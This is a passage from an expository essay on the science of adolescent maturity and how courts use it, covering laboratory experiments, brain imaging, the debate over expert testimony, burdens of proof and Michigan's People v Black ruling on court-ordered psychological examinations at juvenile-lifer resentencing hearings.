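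### Friends and threats in the laboratory

In 2005 Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 adolescents (aged 13 to 16), youths (18 to 22) and adults (24 and older) play a driving game. Players decided how far to let a car run after a traffic light turned yellow. Driving farther earned more points, but waiting too long to stop caused a crash. Gardner and Steinberg randomly assigned people in each age group to play alone or with two others of the same age. Playing with peers roughly doubled risky driving among the adolescents, raised it by half among the youths, and made no difference among the adults.

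Random assignment matters here because reckless teenagers tend to choose reckless friends. If a delinquent boy has delinquent friends, they may have led him into delinquency, or he may have chosen them because he was already inclined to it. In the experiment, chance decided who had company, so the company must have changed how people drove.

It is less clear why peers had this effect. Steinberg and others have proposed that the mere presence of peers, even silent ones, makes adolescents more sensitive to rewards. *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers* describes a later simulated-driving experiment that measured how much each member of a group liked taking risks. Adolescents crashed far more often when their passengers both had a strong taste for risk and told them what to do, which looks more like ordinary pressure. The difference could matter in court, because a boy's claim to leniency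 is more familiar if his friends urged him into a robbery than if they only stood there. Drivers who crash in a simulator also lose only points, so we can't tell from either experiment how much company would affect a decision to rob a store.

Cohen, Breiner and colleagues (2016), in *When Is an Adolescent an Adult?*, tested self-control under threat. They analyzed data from 110 people in New York and Los Angeles: 41 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 35 young adults aged 18 to 21, and 34 adults aged 22 to 25. Lying in a brain scanner, participants saw a series of faces and had to press a button for one expression, such as calm, and hold back for another, such as fear. One screen color meant that a loud, unpleasant noise could come at any moment, another meant a chance of winning up to $100, and a third meant that nothing would happen. Everyone heard the noise once and won $20 once.

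The team counted mistaken presses as well as correct ones when scoring accuracy, so nobody could do well by pressing at every face. The table gives the gaps between age groups as effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means two group averages differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The older group did better in every row.

| Faces and situation | 13–17 against 22–25 | 18–21 against 22–25 | 13–17 against 18–21 |
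|---|---|---|---|
| Calm faces, nothing expected | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Calm faces, possible money | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Calm faces, possible loud noise | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Fearful faces, nothing expected | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

Cohen and colleagues predicted that people aged 18 to 21 would do worse than older adults when aroused and about as well when calm. They concluded that this held for negative emotion, because the gap of 0.66 under threat was statistically significant and the gap of 0.38 in the neutral condition was not. But with about 35 people in each group, each estimate has a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation, so the two gaps could easily be the same size. The main text reports no direct test of whether the gap widened under threat. The result for fearful faces, 0.80, is better evidence that something about negative emotion still impairs performance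 at this age.

The top row fits poorly with a simple division between calm and excited decisions. Teenagers with an average age of sixteen did much worse than adults even when the faces were calm and the teenagers expected nothing to happen. This does not contradict the finding that reasoning matures by sixteen, because the task measures self-restraint rather than reasoning. But it suggests that weak self-restraint in teenagers does not depend on fear or excitement, even if the gap between teenagers and adults looked largest under threat.

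Advocates have somewhat overstated the experiment's findings. Insel, Tabashneck and colleagues (2022), in *White Paper on the Science of Late Adolescence*, a guide for judges and lawyers, cite it, among other research, as evidence that in emotional situations people aged 18 to 21 respond more like younger teenagers than like people aged 22 to 25. That is right about fearful faces, but under sustained threat the 18- to 21-year-olds fell almost exactly halfway between the other two groups.

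### Abortion, murder and the choice of test

The maturity gap also bears on Scalia's charge that the American Psychological Association had contradicted itself between *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990) and *Roper*. *Hodgson* concerned a state law that required doctors to notify both parents before performing an abortion on a minor. The 2009 American study tested more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, it found that logical reasoning and memory matured by 16, while self-control and concern for the future did not fully mature until the twenties. Steinberg and colleagues concluded that both of the Association's positions could be correct, because a girl deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and can talk to a doctor, unlike a boy caught up in a robbery.

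In *Narrow Assessments Misrepresent Development and Misguide Policy*, Fischer, Stein and Heikkinen (2009) replied that the tests had produced the gap. If most sixteen-year-olds score close to the top on a test, older people have little room to do better, and development appears to stop at sixteen. If a test is so hard that younger teenagers all score near the bottom, development appears to start late. They thought one could easily choose tests that gave the opposite result, with reasoning still improving well into adulthood and psychosocial development finished at sixteen. They also objected that the tests were very different from anything adolescents do in real life.

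Steinberg and colleagues replied that they had chosen measures to match the capacities at issue in the two court cases, and that a fully individual picture of development, however accurate, would be of little use to a legislature that has to set an age. The second point is fair, but the first is incomplete, because a test can match a capacity and still have a ceiling on its scores. In the later international study, a ceiling is unlikely to explain the digit results, since the task went up to eight digits and few adults can reverse that many.

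Larger data sets change the estimated age at which thinking matures. Research by Brenden Tervo-Clemmens, Beatriz Luna and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News, combined nearly two dozen laboratory measures of executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan and to control their attention and actions, from more than 10,000 people in four data sets. Performance improved fast in early adolescence and reached adult levels at about eighteen to twenty. That is two to four years later than Icenogle's plateau, and executive function includes some of the self-control that Steinberg counts as psychosocial. Tervo-Clemmens told Big Think that brain changes in the twenties may make a person's performance more consistent from day to day and across settings, which laboratory tests do not capture well. If so, a twenty-year-old can perform as well as an older adult, but less reliably. The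 team planned to study this by testing people in daily life through their phones.

The tests of self-control also don't agree closely with each other. Researchers gave 810 adolescent twins and triplets in Texas fifteen questionnaires and tasks related to risk-taking. The measures fell into four groups, which the researchers labeled premeditation, fearlessness, poor cognitive control and reward seeking. Most of the variation in the behavioral tasks was specific to each task. A psychosocial maturity score therefore averages measures that are only loosely related, and choosing different measures could put the adult level at a different age.

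The 2009 study's defense of the Association partly succeeds. A fifteen-year-old can reason like an adult in a clinic and behave like a child in a parking lot. But the kind of decision does not determine the person's state of mind. A pregnant girl may be terrified, or under pressure from her boyfriend, and some crimes, like Simmons's, are planned. The Association's two statements, as Scalia described them, were also broader than the study's defense, which concerns particular capacities under particular conditions. The study came out four years after *Roper* and nineteen after *Hodgson*, so it can show that the two positions are compatible but not that the Association had good evidence for both when it filed its briefs.

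Steinberg's more recent essay, *The developmental perspective on juvenile justice policy and practice*, keeps the distinction but raises the later age. On average, people can make thoughtful decisions like adults by sixteen if they are calm and have time, but not until "21 or later" when they are hurried, emotional or with other teenagers. The "or later" is sensible, given that straight line up to thirty.

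### What brain scans show, and the age of twenty-five

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can measure the brain's structure or its activity. Structural scans show the size of different regions, the thickness of the gray matter on the surface (where most nerve cell bodies are), and the white matter fibers that connect regions. During adolescence, gray matter thins, partly because the brain prunes little-used connections, and the fibers gain more of the fatty coating that speeds up signals. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is among the last regions to mature. Lawyers are interested in it because people use it to plan and control impulses.

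Functional brain scans track blood oxygen, which rises where nerve cells are working harder. Researchers compare the signal between tasks, or check which regions' signals rise and fall together. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes a study of the second kind in children, adolescents and young adults, with average ages of about 10, 15 and 22. Activity linked to a chosen region was spread widely in the children, less so in the adolescents, and had begun to concentrate in the young adults. The networks for social and emotional functions changed the most.

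The brain goes on developing after eighteen, though Steinberg notes that many people once thought otherwise. No single experiment established that it matures at twenty-five. That claim seems to have grown out of scanning studies from around 2000 onward, which found change continuing up to the age of their oldest participants. In an influential 2004 study, Nitin Gogtay and colleagues scanned the same children repeatedly as they grew up, and the oldest were about twenty-one. Such a study can show that the cortex is still changing at that age, but not when it stops. Popular accounts turned "still changing in the early twenties" into a finishing date of twenty-five, a convenient round number.

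Later studies do not support the claim that the brain finishes maturing at twenty-five. *Emerging Adulthood* also describes a study in which Lebel and Beaulieu scanned the brain fibers of 103 healthy people aged 5 to 32 and found that the fibers matured from childhood into adulthood. The same article puts the peak of cognitive ability in a person's thirties or later. Cohen and colleagues could not have found an ending at twenty-five, because they used people aged 22 to 25 as their adult group. Insel and colleagues say only that maturation continues through the early twenties. Any precise age depends on what counts as finished. Brains change throughout life, so it cannot mean that change has stopped. If it means that a brain works well enough for some purpose, that purpose has to be specified.

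### The dual-systems model

The best-known explanation of teenage risk-taking is the dual-systems model, which Steinberg and the neuroscientist B. J. Casey developed in separate versions. Brain regions that respond to reward and emotion become especially active early in adolescence, while regions that control impulses mature more slowly. Until they catch up, teenagers have strong impulses that they struggle to control. The model explains why risk-taking should be worse at fifteen than at eight, even though an eight-year-old has less self-control, and why friends should affect how much risk a teenager takes.

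Some of Casey's results fit the view that weak control alone does not explain teenagers' impulsive mistakes. In a task like the one in the threat experiment, accuracy with neutral images improves until the early teens and then levels off, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deficit or Development?* Emotional images cause 13- to 17-year-olds, but not children or adults, to make more impulsive mistakes. If weak control were the only cause, children should have had the most trouble.

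Other findings fit the model badly. In the threat experiment, teenagers and young adults had less activity than adults in one part of the prefrontal cortex when they saw fearful faces, and more activity in a different part while they waited for the noise. The prefrontal cortex evidently does not act as a single brake that strengthens with age. The Texas measures fell into four groups, but a simple version of the model would predict two. A biological timetable common to all humans should also have produced a similar pattern in Jordan and Kenya, unless the tests failed there.

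Dolan (2025), in *Stronger amygdala control network connectivity predicts impulsive choices in older adolescents*, studied links between the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and the brain's control network. Stronger links on the left side went with a preference for money now over more money later, but only in older adolescents and only when the sums were large. Younger adolescents and young adults did not show this pattern. The finding suggests that late adolescence may be distinctive, and not just a stage partway between early adolescence and adulthood. But because the result is specific to one age group, one side of the brain and one size of reward, it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

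Researchers who favor the model consider the popular picture of a teenager as a car without brakes a great oversimplification. The model holds up fairly well as a rough summary of behavior, at least in the United States, but not as a description of two separate parts of the brain.

### Whether a court needs the brain evidence

Morse (2013), in *Brain Overclaim Redux*, argues that brain evidence adds very little to the law of juvenile responsibility. Morse, a professor of law and psychology, accepts the usual reasons for treating young offenders more gently, but he argues that those reasons come from behavior everybody could already see. He jokingly says that lawyers who expect too much from neuroscience have "Brain Overclaim Syndrome".

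Morse begins with how a court decides whether a boy is guilty and how much he is to blame. It considers what he did, what he intended, what he understood and how well he could control himself. Morse calls these criteria folk psychological, meaning that they use the ordinary language of beliefs, desires and intentions. Neurons have no intentions, so a fact about neurons can help a court only if somebody translates it into a fact about the person, such as that he finds it unusually hard to stop once he has started. To do that, researchers must already know which behavior goes with which brain activity. They learn this by studying behavior, so a scan can be no more informative about self-control than the test of self-control used with it.

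A difference in brains also does not determine how the law should treat people. The brains of sixteen-year-olds and thirty-year-olds differ, and so presumably do those of thirty-year-olds and sixty-year-olds, but nobody proposes a separate penalty scale for the middle-aged. It takes a moral argument to show that a given difference reduces blame. Steinberg and Scott offer one in their theory of mitigation, which does not depend on brain imaging.

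Morse also lists practical weaknesses. Most of the studies he had in mind were small, used college students and had not been repeated. Many brain regions are active in opposite states, such as love and hate, so activity in one region reveals little about what a person feels. Scanners take so many measurements that some will look significant by chance unless researchers correct for it, which a team Morse cites demonstrated by scanning a dead salmon. He thinks brain evidence will be least helpful in close cases, where courts most want it, because the defendant's brain will probably be hard to tell from anyone else's. When a defendant's self-control is obviously poor, his behavior is proof enough. Some of these complaints are dated because samples are now much bigger, but the one about close cases does not depend on sample size.

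Cohen and colleagues measured performance and brain activity in the same people during the threat experiment, so their results can be used to check how much the scans add. One prefrontal region was less active in younger participants when they saw fearful faces, and people with more activity there performed better, but that relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age. In another prefrontal region, more activity during the threat went with worse performance, and this relationship remained after adjusting for age. The remaining correlation was only about 0.2, however, so activity there accounted for roughly 5 percent of the differences in performance that age did not explain. A judge who wanted to know how well a nineteen-year-old controls himself under threat would learn much more from his score on the task than from his brain scan.

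One defense of brain evidence is that scans helped psychologists decide what to study. Cohen and colleagues chose to study people aged 18 to 21 partly because earlier imaging had shown that the prefrontal cortex was still developing at that age, with unclear effects on behavior. Imaging therefore contributed to the science, but the behavioral finding is still the one that bears on blame.

Another reply is that behavior alone cannot distinguish people who are unable to control themselves from people who are not trying, and that the brain evidence points to inability. But a person who is not trying will presumably also have less activity in the regions used for control, so a weak signal is compatible with either explanation. Insel and colleagues go further than their data when they attribute the age differences in emotional situations to brain maturation. They observed differences in brains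 and behavior together, but did not establish that one caused the other. Steinberg similarly goes too far in a recent essay when he says that science can help courts work out how much of an adolescent's behavior was voluntary. A fifteen-year-old who robs a store with his friends acts voluntarily in the law's ordinary sense, even if he found it harder to refuse than an adult would.

Morse seems to go too far when he says that better measurement of self-control would be of little use because criminal law will not adopt fine-grained measures of culpability. That may be true of verdicts, but a judge at a *Miller* hearing has to decide how far immaturity contributed to a crime, and could use a good measure of it if one existed. Insel and colleagues want lawyers at such hearings to combine the general science with evidence about the defendant's history and abilities.

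Defendants have had little success using the science in court. In *The False Promise of Adolescent Brain Science in Juvenile Justice*, the law professor Terry Maroney examined cases in which young defendants had tried to use it after *Roper*, and found that most of the attempts failed. Defendants commonly argued that an adolescent with an immature brain could not form the intent that the crime required. This argument was bound to fail because legal intent depends on whether the defendant meant to do the act, and most teenagers who point a gun at a clerk mean to do it. The argument would also have acquitted nearly every teenager, including those who carefully planned their crimes.

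Maroney returned to the subject in *Adolescent Brain Science After Graham v. Florida*, after the Supreme Court had accepted neuroscience as relevant to how adolescents normally develop. Maroney thought the Court in *Graham* had given the science as much weight as it could justify. In Maroney's view, legislators and judges could use it modestly to support a special status for youth that they already had reasons to recognize, but should not rely on it for more. Maroney expected the decision to have its greatest effect on long fixed sentences and on parole, with neuroscience contributing little. *Eads* fits that forecast well, since much of the Michigan court's reasoning was a comparison of the penalties for two crimes.

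Brain measurements might eventually be more useful for predicting reoffending than for judging blame. Morse mentions a 2013 study of offenders in which a neural marker improved forecasts of who would be arrested again. A parole board might want such a test, but a young prisoner's lawyer should be wary of requesting one, because a scan that indicated poor self-control could make the prisoner look both less to blame for his crime and more likely to commit another.

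## Applying group findings to one defendant

The research on adolescents reports averages, but a judge at a *Miller* hearing has to decide about one person. Lawyers and scientists use the term "group-to-individual inference" for drawing a conclusion about one member of a population from a finding about the whole. The problem arises wherever people apply science. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017) gives the example of aspirin, which relieved headaches in decades of trials but may not relieve a particular person's headache. An engineer who knows how often an AI model fails would have the same trouble explaining one particular failure.

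### How far the groups overlap

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sixteen-year-olds score half a standard deviation below adults on average on a test of self-control, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. About 31 percent of the sixteen-year-olds would then score higher than the average adult, and a randomly chosen sixteen-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen adult about 36 percent of the time.

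A wider gap reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. On the same assumptions, the gap of 1.24 that Cohen and colleagues found between teenagers and adults under threat would still leave about 11 percent of the teenagers above the adult average.

Courts can also mistake a statistically significant difference for a large one. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, mention a study in which sixteen-year-olds averaged 2.77, and adults 3.1, on a five-point scale of socially responsible judgment. If that difference is statistically significant, chance alone would rarely produce it. But even a small difference can be significant when the sample is large, so Faigman and colleagues advise judges to look at the effect size too. By convention, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large, but even then about a fifth of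 the younger group would score above the adult average.

The studies also drew mostly on ordinary volunteers. A sixteen-year-old boy who has killed someone may be more impulsive than they were, or unusually cold and deliberate, so it is unclear which group's average a court should start from.

Group averages are the right kind of evidence for a rule that covers everyone under eighteen, as in *Roper* and *Graham*. Applying them to one defendant became a problem with *Miller*, which left the choice of sentence to individual hearings. The MacArthur Foundation network points out that no brain scan or single psychological test can directly show how mature a person is.

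### Framework and diagnostic evidence

Faigman and colleagues divide expert testimony into two kinds. Framework evidence describes a general finding, for example that sixteen-year-olds are on average more impulsive than adults. Diagnostic evidence applies the finding to the case, for example by stating that this defendant's impulsiveness led him to shoot. One witness may give both. A diagnostic opinion requires a sound general finding, but even with one, experts may be unable to tell whether it applies to a particular defendant.

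Psychologists have good evidence that people are worse at recognizing strangers of another race, but almost all agree that they cannot tell whether a particular witness picked out the wrong person. Most courts let them explain the research but not judge the witness. Some courts instead object when an expert offers only general research. A North Carolina appeals court thought a judge could properly exclude an eyewitness expert because he had not interviewed the witnesses. In suits over toxic chemicals, judges usually require both general and individual evidence, for example that benzene can cause leukemia and that it caused the plaintiff's leukemia.

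Faigman and colleagues suspect that courts mostly follow what experts in each field usually do. For example, fingerprint examiners have testified that a print matched one person and excluded everyone else in the world, while DNA analysts, who have a far more powerful method, give only the probability of a chance match.

American courts use one of two main rules to decide whether a jury may hear an expert. *Frye v. United States* (1923) requires that the expert's method be generally accepted in its field. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which binds federal courts and which most states have adopted, requires the judge to decide whether the method is valid. The judge considers whether the method has been tested, its error rate, the standards controlling its use, whether it has been peer reviewed and how widely scientists accept it. Neither decision addresses how to apply group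 findings to an individual. Faigman and colleagues draw five requirements from the two cases and their successors: relevance, qualifications, validity, added value and freedom from undue prejudice. They would exclude testimony that fails any of these, and argue that judges should apply each requirement differently to framework and diagnostic evidence.

Research is relevant only if it bears on the legal question and its findings apply to the events in the case. Framework evidence about adolescents can fall short on the second requirement, since a driving game is very different from a murder. A diagnostic opinion is about the defendant, but it may depend on a skill the witness doesn't practice. Faigman and colleagues give the example of doctors, who learn to identify an illness so that they can treat it and are much less used to working out what caused it. Similarly, a psychologist who treats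 angry teenagers may have little practice in judging how far immaturity explains a shooting.

The two kinds of expert also need different qualifications. A framework expert must know the research thoroughly but doesn't need clinical experience. A diagnostic expert needs training in examining people and experience with the kind of person and legal question involved.

Diagnostic evidence of maturity looks weakest on validity. Other scientists can repeat an experiment on age and self-control, but checking a diagnostic expert's accuracy requires comparing the expert's opinions with the right answers. Laboratories can do this for fingerprint examiners by giving them prints from known people. Faigman and colleagues note that it is impossible for insanity, because no independent standard exists, and the same seems true of maturity. Nobody learns how mature a boy was on the night of a killing, so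 a psychologist could be wrong for decades without finding out.

Where such checks are impossible, Faigman and colleagues would have the judge decide whether the expert followed a procedure that knowledgeable peers accept. This would exclude careless work, but experts who all follow the same procedure can all be wrong. Faigman and colleagues themselves give the example of bite-mark comparison, which its practitioners would vouch for even though outside reviewers have discredited it.

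Expert testimony must also add something to what jurors know. Most jurors already know that teenagers can be rash, so a framework expert helps them more by explaining that a boy may reason like an adult and still lack an adult's self-control. They may then be able to apply this to the facts without a diagnostic expert. Both kinds of evidence may also prejudice jurors. Framework evidence may lead them to overcorrect and assume that every sixteen-year-old is incapable of restraint, while diagnostic evidence may lead them to accept a guess because a doctor made it.

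The psychologists Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida think this division is too sharp, and argue that a qualified scientist may offer an opinion about an individual if it is stated as a probability. Risk assessment is a good model. One program reports, for example, that between 20 and 32 percent of people with a given score will commit a violent act within several months, with 26 percent as the best estimate. A court can use that figure because researchers followed people with known scores and counted how many committed violent acts. Researchers cannot do the same for maturity at the time of a crime, so a psychologist who put a probability on it would be guessing at the number too.

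Both kinds of expert testified in *People of Michigan v. Jason Benjamin Symonds* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2025). Symonds was sixteen when he sexually assaulted and murdered a five-year-old girl. At his *Miller* hearing, almost thirty years later, his lawyers called Daniel Keating, a developmental psychologist who had not reviewed anything about Symonds or his crime. Keating explained the science and accepted that a sixteen-year-old could be irreparably corrupt, but said there was no scientific way to identify such people. The other expert, Matthew Mendel, who had talked to Symonds, linked the crime to the sexual abuse Symonds had suffered as a child and called him fully rehabilitated.

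The trial judge was skeptical of what Symonds had told Mendel. Symonds had left out that he lured the girl into a basement, and nothing else in the record supported his statement that he had tried to comfort her. The judge again imposed life without parole. The appeals court sent the case back because the judge had counted Symonds's failure to take responsibility twice, once in assessing his chance of reform and once as a separate reason for a harsher sentence.

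Diagnostic opinions that rely on an interview often share Mendel's difficulty, because the defendant supplies much of the evidence and has a strong reason to distort it. Keating's testimony had the opposite problem. The appeals judges thought it reasonable to count Symonds's age in his favor because the brain does not fully develop until about twenty-five. Brain research gives little support for that figure, and even if the figure were right, the reasoning would apply to every sixteen-year-old, so it cannot help a judge tell one from another.

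### What a test result would be worth

Even a fairly accurate test of maturity could mislead a court about young offenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 offenders of the same age are mature, and that a test correctly classifies 80 percent of the mature offenders and 80 percent of the immature ones. It will correctly label 160 of the mature offenders as mature, but it will also give that label to 160 of the 800 immature ones. Only half of the 320 offenders labeled mature will actually be mature.

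Now suppose that 80 percent of an older group of 1,000 are mature. The same test correctly labels 640 of them and wrongly labels 40 of the immature ones, so a finding of "mature" is right 94 percent of the time. Only the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait, has changed. A prosecutor who told a judge that the test is 80 percent accurate would be correct in both cases but would badly mislead the judge about the younger offender.

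### A burden of proof that changes with age

Faigman and Geiser's *Using Burdens of Proof to Allocate the Risk of Error* (2022) proposed to deal with the problem of applying group findings to one defendant through the burden of proof, the rule about which side must prove a fact and how convincingly. Most civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the fact is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two, and the U.S. Supreme Court requires it before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital.

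Faigman and Geiser say the burden should be heavier when the fact is rarer and when a mistake would do more harm. Maturity is rarer among younger offenders, and Faigman and Geiser consider an excessive sentence much worse than one that is too light. Because they accept that reasonable people can disagree about the harm, they base the steps mainly on how common maturity is at each age.

| Age at the crime | Who must prove it | What they must prove | Standard |
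|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Prosecution | Defendant was mature | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| 18–20 | Prosecution | Defendant was mature | Clear and convincing evidence |
| 21–23 | Prosecution | Defendant was mature | Preponderance of the evidence |
| 24–26 | Defendant | Defendant was not mature | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Over 26 | Defendant | Defendant was not mature | Beyond a reasonable doubt |

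The bans in *Roper* and *Graham* would remain, and no proof of maturity could overcome them. In other cases, the judge or jury would first decide whether the offender was mature, using the standard for his age. Faigman and Geiser describe this burden as a thumb on the scales. The judge or jury would then weigh the other sentencing factors, such as remorse, education and family support, so a finding of immaturity would not fix the sentence.

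One advantage of the scheme over a single age line is that protection from execution weakens in stages. Under *Roper*, a killer loses that protection on his eighteenth birthday. Under this scheme, a man of twenty-eight who was truly childlike could still try to prove it. William Berry has suggested a looser alternative, a gray area around the age of maturity, but Faigman and Geiser think burdens of proof would give sentencers more guidance.

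The stages are uneven, however. If the evidence about a twenty-three-year-old is evenly balanced, he wins, because the prosecution has not shown that he was probably mature. A twenty-four-year-old would lose if the evidence showed only that he was probably immature, because he would need clear and convincing proof. Faigman and Geiser skip the obvious step in between, requiring the defendant to prove immaturity by a preponderance.

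A deeper problem is that nobody knows what share of people are mature at each age. Faigman and Geiser say that few offenders under eighteen and the great majority of twenty-five-year-olds are mature, but they give no percentages and concede that there is no agreed measure of maturity. In the international data, psychosocial scores kept rising to age thirty, so the share of people who count as mature at twenty-two depends on the passing score. The science supports increasing responsibility in steps with age, but it doesn't settle where each step should go.

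Rarity also probably should not raise the standard of proof at all. In the invented example, the same test result meant that a younger offender had an even chance of being mature, while an older one was almost certainly mature. A judge who understood this would want stronger evidence against the younger offender even under the same standard. Raising the standard as well would count his age twice. The best reply is that people tend to neglect base rates, as psychologists have long found, and a rule can correct for a mistake that many judges would otherwise make.

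Faigman and Geiser expect most of the evidence from both sides to be narrative. A prosecutor might stress careful planning and a cover-up, and a defense lawyer might stress a low IQ and extreme gullibility. If such evidence can't establish maturity beyond a reasonable doubt, the prosecution will lose every case against a seventeen-year-old, and the supposedly flexible burden will work as a flat age rule. If judges find the evidence convincing anyway, the burden will protect young defendants less than its wording implies.

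The Supreme Court has not required such a scheme, and *Jones* weighs against doing so, so a state would have to adopt one itself. Michigan has a partial version. Since 2022, its prosecutors have had to overcome a presumption against life without parole by clear and convincing evidence, and its courts have extended this protection to offenders up to the age of twenty. But Michigan's burden covers the whole case for the sentence, including the offender's chance of reform, while Faigman and Geiser would apply it only to maturity.

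### Immaturity then and reform later

Faigman and Geiser argue that the Supreme Court confuses how mature an offender was at the time of the crime with how likely he is to change. His maturity at the time is a fact about the past that affects his blame, while his reform is a forecast that matters mainly to whether the state needs to keep him locked up. A boy who acted on a childish impulse may grow into a dangerous man, and one who coolly planned a murder may be harmless at forty-five.

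Faigman and Geiser think the forecast is much the harder of the two. Researchers know a good deal about average maturity at each age, but they predict violence poorly even for groups. Faigman and Geiser quote a 2013 review by Kimberly Larson and colleagues, who found no basis for a reliable expert opinion on whether a given adolescent will be reformed years or decades later. They also cite a 2004 report in which the Texas Defender Service checked the disciplinary records of 155 defendants in death penalty cases and found that experts' predictions of danger had been wrong 95 percent of the time. The group defends people facing execution, and behavior under guard is an imperfect guide to behavior outside, but these limitations probably don't explain so many errors.

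After *Montgomery*, courts resentenced many prisoners who had received life without parole as juveniles, and some were released. Their records give a rough test of the belief that such offenders would always be dangerous. In *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers*, Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli examined the Philadelphia cases resentenced by the end of 2019. According to Montclair State University's *New Study Finds 1% Recidivism Rate Among Released Philly Juvenile Lifers* (2020), 1.14 percent of those released had a new conviction for any offense.

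A longer follow-up found a higher rate. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Incarcerated as a child, reentering as an adult*, a summary of research by Tierney Huppert and colleagues, puts reoffending in the Philadelphia group at 4.2 percent over five years. The extra time at liberty probably explains part of the increase, and the two figures may be based on different measures of reoffending. Huppert and colleagues also studied 47 former juvenile lifers more closely, who on average had entered prison at about sixteen and served 33 years. None had been arrested since release.

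A prediction that everyone in the Philadelphia group would reoffend would have been wrong for roughly 96 percent of them. That share would probably be lower among all juvenile lifers, because officials had some choice over whom to release and presumably kept the prisoners who worried them most. Age also accounts for much of the result. People near fifty commit few violent crimes, even if they first offended as adults, so a clean record at that age doesn't prove that a man was immature at sixteen. It does weaken the case for holding him until he dies, since the public is equally safe whether he matured or just got old.

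The Philadelphia results are a poor test of individual forecasts because judges had not picked these teenagers out as beyond reform. Pennsylvania had made life without parole automatic for the more serious degrees of murder. To test a forecast of incorrigibility, the state would have to release people whom judges had called incorrigible, which the sentence is meant to prevent. Faigman and colleagues describe the same obstacle for predictions of crime in general. When a court believes the prediction, it locks the person up, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

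### People v. Black

The Michigan Supreme Court's *People v Black* (2026) concerns a defendant who brought his own diagnostic expert. In 1987 Donyelle Black, aged fifteen, and another boy waited outside a Dairy Queen for someone to rob, then robbed Wanda Sutherland at gunpoint. Black ordered her into the woods, where he beat, raped and shot her. The trial court sentenced him to life without parole.

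After *Miller* and *Montgomery*, prosecutors asked for the same sentence. Black's lawyers called Carol Holden, a forensic psychologist who had interviewed him for four hours over Zoom. Holden said that at fifteen he had been impulsive and immature, as boys of that age are, but had also lacked empathy and remorse, which is not typical. She no longer saw these traits in him and thought he showed potential for rehabilitation. The prosecution called no witnesses. The judge ruled that it did not have to prove anything and reimposed the sentence.

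In 2022 the state's highest court put the burden of proof on the prosecution, and Black became entitled to a second hearing. Prosecutors asked the judge either to make Black be examined by their own expert, Kris Mohandie, or to exclude Holden's evidence. The judge agreed and gave Black that choice. Black appealed under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves.

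On July 30, 2026, all seven justices ruled that a judge may require such a choice. They relied on three U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), Texas had used a court-ordered psychiatric examination to argue for a death sentence, and the Court held this unconstitutional because the defendant had offered no psychiatric evidence. But *Buchanan v. Kentucky* (1987) and *Kansas v. Cheever* (2013) allow prosecutors to use an examination to rebut psychiatric evidence that a defendant offers. Without such an examination, he could tell his story through an expert whom no one could effectively challenge. Justice Hood reasoned that if prosecutors may use an examination for rebuttal, a judge may order one once the defendant indicates that he intends to call a psychologist.

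A hearing would now proceed as follows.

1. Before it begins, the defendant indicates whether he intends to call a psychologist who has examined him. If he does, the judge may order an examination by the prosecution's expert.
2. The prosecution presents its case first. It must overcome the presumption against life without parole without using the examination or anything derived from it.
3. When the prosecution has finished, the defendant makes his final decision about calling his expert. If he decides not to, the prosecution cannot use its examination at all.
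4. If he does call his expert, the prosecution may respond with its own, but only on the subjects that the defense expert covered.

The justices also limited the examination to genuine psychological assessment and warned prosecutors not to use it as a "back door" for interrogation. They threw out the trial judge's order carrying the evidence from the first hearing into the second, so Black has not yet committed to calling Holden.

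Black's lawyer, Deborah LaBelle, called the ruling "fair", according to Michigan Public's *Michigan high court expands resentencing for youthful offenders, sets psychologist testimony rules* (2026). She said that prosecutors already have plenty of evaluations by state psychologists, and that these almost always show growth and remorse. The county prosecutor's office also welcomed the decision, because it would give judges a fuller picture of the defendant.

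The compromise is sensible, but the ban on using the examination in the prosecution's main case may be hard to enforce. A prosecutor who has read Mohandie's report will know which records to look for and which witnesses to call. In death penalty cases, Tennessee restricts prosecutors' access to such reports until the jury has convicted the defendant and he has confirmed that he will use his own expert. The Michigan justices mentioned this precaution but didn't require it. Justice Thomas, concurring, added that the court had not decided who should choose the examiner. When a defendant in Michigan pleads insanity, the court first appoints a state forensic center or another qualified examiner, not an expert picked by the prosecution.

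Thomas also noted that either side may still call experts who have not examined the defendant. A lawyer who calls only a framework witness like Keating can therefore avoid the prosecution's examination of the defendant. This gives defendants a reason to rely on the stronger science, though the witness then says nothing specific about them.

Nobody had asked the justices whether psychologists can reliably make the assessments these hearings require. Holden had to assess Black's mind at fifteen by interviewing him at about fifty, and Mohandie would have to do the same. If they disagree, the judge will have two opinions about Black's mind in 1987 and no way to check either. Because the prosecution has the burden of proof, an even split between them should count in Black's favor.

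## Deciding whether protection should extend to ages eighteen to twenty-five

Donyelle Black is entitled to a *Miller* hearing because he was fifteen when he killed. A Michigan man who commits the same murder at twenty-one gets no such hearing, because life without parole is automatic at his age. *Roper* drew the line at eighteen, where society already drew it for many purposes. Since 2021, courts in three states have used their own constitutions to protect emerging adults, meaning people aged eighteen to twenty. Each court then had to explain why the protection should end at the age it chose.

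### Four rulings in three states

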